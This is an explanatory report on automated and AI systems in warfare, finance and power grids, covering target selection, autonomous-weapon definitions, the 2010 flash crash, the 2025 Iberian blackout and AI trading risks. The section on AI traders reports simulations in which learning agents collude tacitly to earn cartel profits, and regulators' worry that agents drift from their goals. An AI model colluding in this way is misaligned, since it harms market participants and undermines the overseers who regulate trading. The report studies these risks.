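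US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, and Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, which is the most time a single person could have spent checking each one. A team of 20 working around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each. The total therefore doesn't show whether people examined the suggestions carefully or how many they rejected.

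Review time was also central to the 2024 claims about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly proposed people in Gaza as targets. Officers allegedly spent very little time on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli army disputed the claims. If the claims are accurate, a person formally approved every attack, but the system in effect chose many of the targets. Research on over-trust in automation suggests that this can easily happen.

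### Logistics and planning tools

Much military software does jobs other than choosing targets, such as planning fuel deliveries. A planning tool might work out which 30 trucks should carry fuel to 12 bases, an optimisation much like economic dispatch in a power grid. An officer can usually read such a plan and change it before the trucks leave, but a mistake could still leave a unit without fuel during a battle.

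Official counts of military AI tend to mix support tools with weapons, so a program that forecasts demand for spare parts counts as much as one that finds targets for missiles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. The GAO questioned officials from ten projects, which had tasks that included identifying targets, processing surveillance data and improving tactical decisions.

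### The Pentagon's definition

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of US policy Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year. RTVI reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September.

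Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". The new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the test is the same (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

The directive only determines when a weapon needs an extra level of review, Lawfare explains. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although many people believe it does. The 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. The earlier version didn't require a human in the loop either, and the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*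 noted before the revision.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't define "appropriate." Just Security reports that the US told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. For example, a crew defending a ship has seconds to act, while a general planning an air campaign may have weeks.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and at 30 km an hour, each could be up to 10 km from its last reported position, within an area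 of about 310 square kilometres. If the drones search that area and attack any tanks they find, it is hard to argue that the operator selected those tanks, some of which may never have belonged to the formation.

### One drone under several definitions

Anduril, an American defence company, makes two loitering drones, the Altius 600 and 700. They can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate their attacks. How they are classified depends on whether one looks at what they can do, how the company markets them or how soldiers use them.

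| What one looks at | Role of the operator | Category |
|---|---|---|
| What the drone is technically able to do | none needed after launch | plausibly autonomous |
| Anduril's marketing | watches and can intervene | operator-supervised |
| Reported use, from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive | approves or aborts each attack | semi-autonomous |

Just Security treats a weapon as fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to act without an operator. But the directive refers to what a weapon "can" do, so its classification may depend largely on how approval works. A drone can't engage alone if its software blocks each attack until the operator presses a button, but it arguably can if only a written order requires that approval. In that case, a new order could change how a whole fleet behaves overnight.

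The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a test similar to the Pentagon's. A weapon meets the ICRC's test if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A landmine arguably meets both tests, since no person chooses its victim. But the directive doesn't apply to mines, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The directive also excludes cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles, such as driverless fuel trucks. An inventory based on the ICRC's test could therefore include millions of weapons that one based on the directive would omit.

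CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software. Suppose a program assigns targets to 50 drones, and each drone flies only to the target it receives. Someone who examines the drones one at a time will find none that selects a target, because the program does that. Under the proposed definition, the program would be an autonomous weapon if it assigned targets without a person's approval.

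The wording can also affect companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a system in which Claude suggests targets and an officer approves each attack isn't a fully autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves every suggestion within seconds. The classification still depends on the operator's role rather than how advanced the technology is, and Lawfare credits the 2023 directive with separating AI from autonomy more clearly than the 2012 version did.

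### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. As of March 2026, they still had not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

According to RTVI, three people familiar with closed talks in September told the Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from a draft text over about 15 hours on the last day. The deleted passages required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, made ethical considerations mandatory, and required a person to check targets selected by AI before a strike. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The sources may have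 had their own reasons to talk, but their account is specific enough that other delegations could dispute it if it were wrong.

The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, agreed on a two-year process to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the agreement a missed opportunity.

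About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a committee resolution in October that called for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of those states don't belong to the convention, which has only 128 members. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters could start negotiations there, but a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the most advanced weapons.

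The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Under these rules, a ship's gun that only shoots at missiles would probably remain legal, while a drone that searches for soldiers by itself would not. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because governments would have to agree on how much testing is enough to show that a weapon is predictable.

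### Figures from the war in Ukraine

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in the Reuters article *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, published in The Straits Times. Both figures cover all drones, including those a pilot steers until impact.

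Figures on drone use can't serve as upper limits on automatic guidance. If 80% of strike missions use drones and a quarter of those drones guide themselves at the end of their flight, self-guiding drones play a part in 20% of missions. But some of the remaining missions may use cruise missiles, which also guide themselves and would raise the total.

The number of people involved is better evidence of how much remains manual. CSIS says a typical strike needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to make the decision. That comes to three to six people for one small drone to hit one target. CSIS also reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but doesn't give a percentage.

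Whether long-range weapons count as automated depends almost entirely on the definition. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities, so 96% were drones. A basic Shahed flies itself to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Practically all of these weapons count as automated if guiding themselves is enough, but very few do if they have to choose their own targets.

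The strongest claim that a weapon chooses its own targets is about Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any contact with an operator. Ukraine can examine the wreckage of crashed drones, which may show which computer and cameras a drone carried but is much weaker evidence of how often it picked its own target. Ukraine also has an interest in emphasising the danger, since it depends on other countries for air defences.

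CSIS seems to contradict itself on whether fully autonomous systems are in use. It writes that no one has "fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone, and later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement appears to set a higher standard, requiring a drone to plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find a target and decide how to strike it. A drone that follows a route planned by a person and then picks a target would fail that standard but meet the Pentagon's definition.

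The CSIS paper argues that the United States should invest in software to coordinate drones and start experimenting with autonomy now. That is a reason to stress how far Russia and Ukraine have got, so the paper's remark about "marketing noise" is more credible because it weakens the paper's own case. Manufacturers have a more direct interest, and Just Security warns that defence companies describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. This could mean exaggerating a drone's autonomy to one buyer and playing it down to another.

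### Why there is no overall share

Nobody can calculate an automated share for military systems, most obviously because armed forces don't publish how often they use each mode. They keep this secret partly because an enemy could exploit it. They may not always have complete records themselves. Three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although some of the projects were still at an early stage. The office that teaches Pentagon staff about the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

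Even with full access to the records, the measured share of autonomy would depend on what is counted. In a hypothetical week, an army launches 1,000 small drones, and a person picks every target. Of these drones, 300 have automatic terminal guidance, and pilots turn it on in 150 flights, which produce 90 of the week's 200 hits. The autonomous share is then 30% of drones by equipment, 15% of flights by use, 45% of hits, and 0% of target choices.

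| Unit | Calculation | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with terminal guidance | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Flights that use it | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |
| Hits that follow from it | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Targets chosen by a machine | 0 / 1,000 | 0% |

Surveys of weapons usually count models rather than individual weapons, because model names are often public. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) did this in its 2017 survey of systems with autonomous functions. A missile defence system on five ships and a drone produced by the thousand each count once, so the results show how many kinds of weapon have a given autonomous function but not how many weapons are in service or how often they are used. The survey also predates the mass use of small drones in Ukraine, where forces now use about 400 types and hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

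Measures of how often a weapon operates automatically are unstable when its crew can switch the automatic mode on and off. A warship might spend 300 days at sea and turn on its gun's automatic mode for ten hours, or 0.14% of that time. If missiles attack only during those hours, every shot the gun fires that year may be automatic. Another ship with the same gun might never turn the mode on or fire a shot, so its automated share would be zero by time and undefined by shots fired.

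## Chain reactions between automated systems

Many automated systems change the conditions they respond to. A program that sells after a price fall pushes the price down further, which may trigger another program to sell. On a grid, a power plant that disconnects because the voltage is too high can raise the voltage at neighbouring plants.

### A simple model of a falling price

Suppose bad news lowers a share price by *x*. Some programs sell whenever the price falls, and their sales lower it by another *kx*. That second fall triggers sales that lower the price by *k*²*x*, and so on. If *k* is at least 0 and below 1, the total fall is

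$$x+kx+k^2x+k^3x+\dots=\frac{x}{1-k}$$

With *k* = 0.5, an initial fall of 1% ends as a fall of 2%. With *k* = 0.9, it ends as 10%.

| Rounds of selling | Total fall, *k* = 0.5 | Total fall, *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.50% | 1.90% |
| 5 | 1.97% | 4.69% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 6.86% |
| 50 | 2.00% | 9.95% |

When *k* reaches 1, each round is as large as the one before, and the fall has no limit in the model. Real falls end because sellers run out of shares, buyers find the price attractive, or the exchange halts trading.

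Automation shortens each round. Fifty rounds take five seconds if programs need a tenth of a second for each, but about seven weeks if people need a day for each, which gives them time to notice what is happening.

The value of *k* depends on buyers as well as sellers. If each 1% fall triggers $100 million of sales, and those sales lower the price by another 0.5%, *k* is 0.5. If half the buyers then withdraw and the same sales lower the price by 1%, *k* rises to 1, even though the selling programs have not changed. Testing those programs on a normal day would not reveal the danger.

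Automated systems can also dampen a disturbance. If programs buy after a fall and *k* is −0.5, an initial fall of 1% shrinks to about 0.67%. Governors in power stations work like this, raising output when the frequency drops.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, E-mini S&P 500 futures lost more than 5% in under five minutes and regained most of it within half an hour. The official account, a joint SEC and CFTC report titled *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, begins with a fund company that wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

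The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The pension fund's algorithm in the earlier example also followed volume, but it would have stopped buying once the price passed the trader's limit.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, but they seldom hold much for long, so they soon began selling, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, so this trading made it sell faster. For example, suppose volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 because fast traders are passing the same contracts around. A program set to sell 9% of volume then raises its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even though no new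 long-term buyer has arrived.

At 2:45:28 the CME's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds because the next trades could have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price steadied, then rose. The program followed the same rule throughout, selling about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, as the price fell, and the rest during the recovery.

Meanwhile, the fall had spread to individual shares. Many market makers' programs stopped quoting when they detected unusual prices, which was a sensible precaution for each firm but left few buyers. Some orders were then filled against placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to trade, at prices as low as one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

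#### How far high-frequency trading was to blame

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared E-mini transactions on 6 May with those on the three previous days. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This is evidence against the idea that these firms started the crash or suddenly stopped trading during it. They may still have made it worse, since quickly reselling contracts may do harm when one seller is selling an enormous amount, even if it is harmless on an ordinary day.

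The selling program doesn't fully explain the crash either. Its rule limited it to roughly 9% of volume, so it wasn't directly involved in most trades. In 2015 US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini through large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. How much his orders contributed is still disputed. Feedback may make it hard to measure each cause's share precisely, because in the model with *k* at 0.9, a small extra push has ten times the effect it would have without feedback.

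#### Evidence from calmer days and a longer crisis

CFTC staff found no systematic rise in end-of-day volatility as US futures trading became more automated. That weakens the claim that automation makes markets generally unstable. But end-of-day prices can't show a crash that reverses within the day. In that data, a futures contract that starts at 100, drops to 94 and closes at 99 looks the same as one that drifted down by 1%.

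Ibikunle and colleagues used their estimates of HFT to study a longer crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic. Across 2010–2023, stocks with more liquidity-supplying HFT had narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, while stocks with more liquidity-taking HFT had wider ones. These gaps widened sharply across the market during the pandemic, but the link between liquidity-supplying HFT and narrower gaps became 28% stronger. The researchers conclude that the fragility seen in short episodes such as the flash crash does not necessarily appear in a long crisis.

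The measures in the pandemic evidence have one value per stock per day, so a market maker that stopped trading for five minutes and then traded normally would hardly affect them. This evidence is therefore compatible with the flash crash, because fast traders may supply liquidity reliably over weeks and still fail to supply enough in a particular minute.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

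In April 2025, a chain reaction in the electricity grid cut power across Spain and Portugal within about 90 seconds of the first rapid rise in voltage. More than 50 million people lost power, in some regions for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which carried out the main investigation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

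This blackout began with voltage, which varies from place to place, unlike frequency, which is the same everywhere on a connected grid in normal operation. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the nearby voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A long high-voltage line that carries little electricity tends to produce reactive power.

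#### Half an hour of preparation

From 12:03, power on the Iberian grid began to swing back and forth, first at 0.63 cycles a second and later at 0.2. Operators in Spain and France calmed these swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These actions also raised the voltage, because there were more lines in service and they were more lightly loaded. The voltage was still within the allowed range at 12:32.

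Large wind and solar plants in Spain then reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. They operated at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power they absorbed was a constant fraction of their output, whatever the voltage:

$$Q=P\tan(\arccos(\mathrm{pf}))$$

At a power factor of 0.98, reactive power is about 20% of output. Albustami and Taha (2025) therefore calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption, just when the grid needed more.

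#### How the disconnections spread

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
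| 12:33:24 | the direct-current link to France disconnects | |

The megawatt figures come from ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The plants connected through the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr, more than the earlier reduction had removed. When a protection relay disconnected them, the voltage rose elsewhere and reached the limits of other relays. The second group of plants disconnected 19 seconds after the first, and the third a second later.

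The voltage corresponds to the price in the price model, and each disconnection corresponds to a sale. The relays that spread the blackout had fixed limits and affected each other only through the voltage, without machine learning or direct communication.

Just before the Granada disconnection, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) transmission grid was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. A relay may measure the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the operator's screen still shows an acceptable value. Albustami and Taha report that the panel documented such disconnections.

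Many relays also had settings that differed from the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Some relays disconnected plants instantly, although a short delay might have kept them connected through a brief voltage spike. Spain left little room for such errors because it occasionally allowed grid voltage to reach 435 kV, and some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage.

#### Who should have controlled the voltage

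Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, put most of the responsibility on power plants. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), it said that the first disconnections were incorrect because the voltage wasn't in the range that permits them, and that conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It said its own equipment worked correctly.

The expert panel supports much of this but finds a wider range of causes. Several conventional plants did miss their reactive power targets too often, but the rules didn't specify how quickly they should respond and set no financial penalty. Wind and solar plants could have controlled voltage automatically, but Spain didn't require it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, adds that Red Eléctrica had already identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve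 a change.

The operator also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff connected them by hand. Only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, partly because staff had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the earlier swings. The rest might have helped, but nobody could have chosen which to connect and connected them in the final seconds. The panel recommends switching them automatically. It also recommends that wind and solar plants respond to voltage, which would give the grid more automatic feedback to dampen disturbances.

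#### Why the automatic defences failed

As the grid lost generation, the frequency fell and relays began cutting off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on lines, which raises the voltage, and high voltage was already causing plants to disconnect.

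Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar along with the homes beneath it. Suppose a neighbourhood uses 10 MW while its rooftop solar produces 12 MW. Disconnecting the neighbourhood removes 2 MW of net supply from a grid that is already short of power. The expert panel suggests a rule that blocks disconnection when power is flowing out of an area.

In the panel's simulations, even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe, though many commentators blamed a lack of it. Inertia slows changes in frequency, but this cascade spread through voltage.

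The automatic disconnection of the lines to France contained the damage by stopping the loss of synchronism from spreading further into Europe, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. The relays at the border and at the solar plants worked in much the same way, cutting a connection when a measurement crossed a limit, but they had opposite effects on the rest of the grid.

### Data centres that disconnect together

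Customers can also disconnect from a grid all at once. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV power line in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. The fault caused a series of voltage dips lasting milliseconds. According to Data Center Dynamics, the data centres automatically switched to their backup supplies. About 60 of them disconnected, which removed roughly 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

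Two reasonable automatic rules appear to have combined badly. After a fault, a power line's switches often try to reconnect it automatically, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. If the fault is permanent, each attempt causes another voltage dip. Protection systems at some data centres count the dips and switch to backup power after several, a logic that NERC (2025) calls "3 strikes you're out". A line that tries to reconnect three times can therefore make every data centre with that rule switch to backup at almost the same moment.

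The sudden loss of demand raised both the frequency and the voltage. Grid companies have long planned for the loss of a large power station, but according to NERC, as reported by NS Energy, they had not planned for so much demand to disappear at once. A similar voltage rise in Spain drove plants off the grid in a growing cascade, but this one did not. The event was closer to herding than to a chain reaction, because most of the data centres responded to the same dips rather than to each other.

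PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, had a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes a third, much larger event on 22 July 2026. A fault on another 230 kV line led about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power at 07:56, the largest such transfer in PJM's experience. PJM brought the imbalance in its area back within limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30.

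Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the grid's equipment had cleared the fault normally and that data centres disconnect too early. The centres' owners may disagree, since a centre that switches to backup has protected its computers and, as Power Magazine points out, its own records show no problem. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert with seven actions that companies on the grid must take. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that losses of computing demand happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

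### Herding and collusion between AI traders

Financial regulators worry that AI agents could behave like the data centres. Breeden warned in June 2026 that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if they drift from their original goals. Firms mostly don't use agents to trade yet (see the section on AI in trading), so the evidence comes from theory and simulations.

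Trading agents are more likely to all sell at once if they are similar. Suppose 100 funds each use an agent that has a 10% chance of selling after an ambiguous headline. If the agents decide independently, about ten will sell, and more than 20 will sell less than once in 1,000 headlines. If all 100 use the same model and always reach the same answer, everybody sells 10% of the time and nobody sells the other 90%. The average number of sellers is ten in both cases. A firm that tested only its own agent would find the same 10% chance either way, so the test wouldn't show the risk of all the funds selling together.

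The Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank are using simulations, including Project Logos, to study which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They could, for example, give half the agents a different language model or different instructions and see whether all the agents still sell together. Breeden also suggested testing whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Her speech described the plans but gave no results.

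#### Collusion without communication

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied another way learning traders can affect each other. They simulated a market in which several traders have information about an asset's value. Trading aggressively on that information moves the price and reduces everyone's profit, so the traders would earn more if they all held back. In a competitive market, however, each trader has a reason to keep trading aggressively.

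The simulated traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps an estimate of how much every action is worth in every situation and adjusts it after seeing the result. Leaving out the value of future rounds, the adjustment is

$$Q_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha r$$

where *r* is the latest profit and α is how much weight it gets. The traders can't send each other messages, and nobody programs them to cooperate. They nevertheless learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competition would allow.

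Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two ways in which this happens. One occurs when prices are fairly free of random noise. A trader can then infer from the price that another has traded aggressively, and the traders learn to respond with a period of aggressive trading that hurts everyone. The threat of this response keeps them cautious, as it might in a human cartel.

The other way requires no threat. Suppose aggressive trading earns 8 on average and cautious trading 6, and a trader has estimated both correctly. One unlucky round of aggressive trading then loses 20. With α at 0.1, the estimate for aggressive trading falls to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2, below the 6 for caution. The trader switches to caution and may rarely try aggressive trading again, so the mistake persists. If all the traders learn by the same method, they can all make this mistake, which happens to be profitable for them as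 a group.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji find that this kind of collusion makes the market less liquid and its prices less informative. The collusion doesn't cause a crash by itself, but in a less liquid market each forced sale moves the price further, which raises *k*.

#### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a result is possible and which assumptions it needs. The collusion result, for instance, refutes the claim that traders must communicate or intend to collude to earn a cartel's profits. Researchers can also rerun a simulated market with one change, which they cannot do with the flash crash.

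The simulation can't show how often the result occurs in real markets. Q-learning traders typically need a very large number of rounds in an unchanging market to settle into a strategy. Real markets change, firms replace programs that lose money, and a new competitor could enter and trade aggressively. Another difficulty is that language-model agents may recognise a simulated crash because their training data may include accounts of past ones. To estimate the real risk, regulators would also need to know how many firms use similar models and how much money those models control, which the surveys described earlier don't cover.

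### Safeguards and their limits

#### Market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. The thresholds were higher in 2010, and that year's flash crash didn't reach them.

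In the price model, a halt interrupts the rounds of selling. People can check whether there is real news, and buyers can return, which lowers *k* before trading resumes. The five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a short halt can help when the problem is a temporary shortage of buyers. If the news is real and the sellers still want to sell, the price will keep falling after the halt.

A trading halt can also shift disruption to other markets. The pause during the 2010 flash crash applied to one futures contract, and many shares reached their most extreme prices after it. A known threshold may even encourage selling. If trading halts after a 7% fall, an investor who must sell that day has a reason to do so when the fall reaches 6.5%. After the flash crash, US regulators added price bands for individual shares, which prevent trades too far from recent prices.

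#### Automatic load shedding and its successors

Engineers can't stop a power grid for 15 minutes to work out what went wrong, because supply and demand have to match at all times. The nearest equivalent to a market's circuit breaker is disconnecting part of the grid to save the rest. Load shedding does this well when power is short, but as Spain and Portugal found, it can do little against a rapid rise in voltage.

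The expert panel recommends that defence plans also respond to voltage, and that grid companies check plants' relay settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on ordinary days. These recommendations are voluntary.

Operators could also look for danger before the first disconnection. Albustami and Taha propose a program that calculates how each possible event, such as the loss of one transformer, would affect the voltage at every relay over the next moments. The program identifies which relays would trip next and searches for the cheapest fast action to prevent it. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid with a cascade like Spain's, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the period it examined. A real control room would need accurate relay settings and measurements from inside the plants, and a lack of such information was part of the problem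 in 2025. When the data are insufficient, the program reports that it can't confirm that a plant is safe, which at least shows operators where they need more information.

#### A market-wide kill switch

EU rules already require firms to be able to stop their own algorithms. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether authorities also need a way to restrict or halt all trading if AI models malfunction and cause a crash, which she compared to circuit breakers and kill switches. The Bank is examining the idea but has not proposed a design. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, MPs on the Treasury Committee had criticised the Bank and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

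A switch that stopped only faulty AI would have to identify the faulty AI's orders, which labels like CME's don't make possible. Regulators could require a new label, but in a crisis they would also have to tell a faulty agent from a sound one that was selling for good reasons.

Stopping all automated orders would be easier but much more drastic. In the CFTC's data on the E-mini, only about 9% of volume had no automated order on either side. Stopping these orders would remove programs that buy as well as those that sell, so the remaining manual sales could move the price much further. It would also leave some firms with unfinished trades. For example, an arbitrage firm that had bought shares but not yet sold the matching futures would be exposed to any further fall, and might telephone a broker to sell the shares at any price.

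Officials may also not have enough time to agree that AI is at fault and stop a market. In 2010, the E-mini lost more than 5% in under five minutes. Officials could let a program trigger the switch after a price move of a set size, but the switch would then be a circuit breaker that applies only to some traders.

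## Human supervision and manual fallback

Grid operators, traders and missile crews are supposed to step in when an automated system goes wrong. They have to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. If they fail at any step, they may be formally in charge but unable to change what happens.

### Bainbridge's argument

Automation can make an operator's job harder, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator of a chemical plant may then spend years watching a program and take over only when something unusual happens, which is when the job needs the most skill.

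Suppose a plant needs an operator to take over manually once every two years, and five crews share the shifts. Each crew will handle a takeover about once in ten years. If engineers make the system five times as reliable, that becomes once in 50 years, and most operators will retire without ever having done it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

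Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored a process for years may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

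Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

### The failed alarms of 14 August 2003

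FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, lost its control-room alarms on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. The blackout that followed left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The times below come from *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

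| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | the last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:32 | a neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly disconnected |
| 14:41 | the main server fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | the backup fails |
| 15:05 | a major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
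| 15:32 | a second major line disconnects |
| 15:41 | a third major line disconnects |
| 15:42 | an operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working |
| about 16:06 | the cascade begins |

The control system was still collecting correct measurements, so the operators could have found the problems by checking their screens one by one. They didn't know they needed to, because a frozen alarm system shows no new alarms, just like a working one when nothing is wrong. The IT staff had received automatic messages about the failed servers but didn't tell the operators. After the restart, the IT staff also didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

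The operators also misunderstood information they had. When the neighbouring company called about the line, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because his own system had not shown the event. Other callers described possible line failures and overloads. The operators continued to believe the grid was normal despite these calls.

MISO, which oversaw reliability in the region, might have warned them. But its own analysis software was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, at first because an analyst who had fixed a fault forgot to turn the automatic schedule back on before going to lunch.

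An hour passed between the loss of the first of the three lines and the start of the cascade, compared with about 90 seconds in the Iberian blackout. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that the investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. Operators had enough time to make that decision but didn't know there was one to make. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them that its alarm system had failed, although Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" 20 years earlier.

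### Patriot crews and automatic mode

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Patriot air defence system received alarms, but some were false. Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

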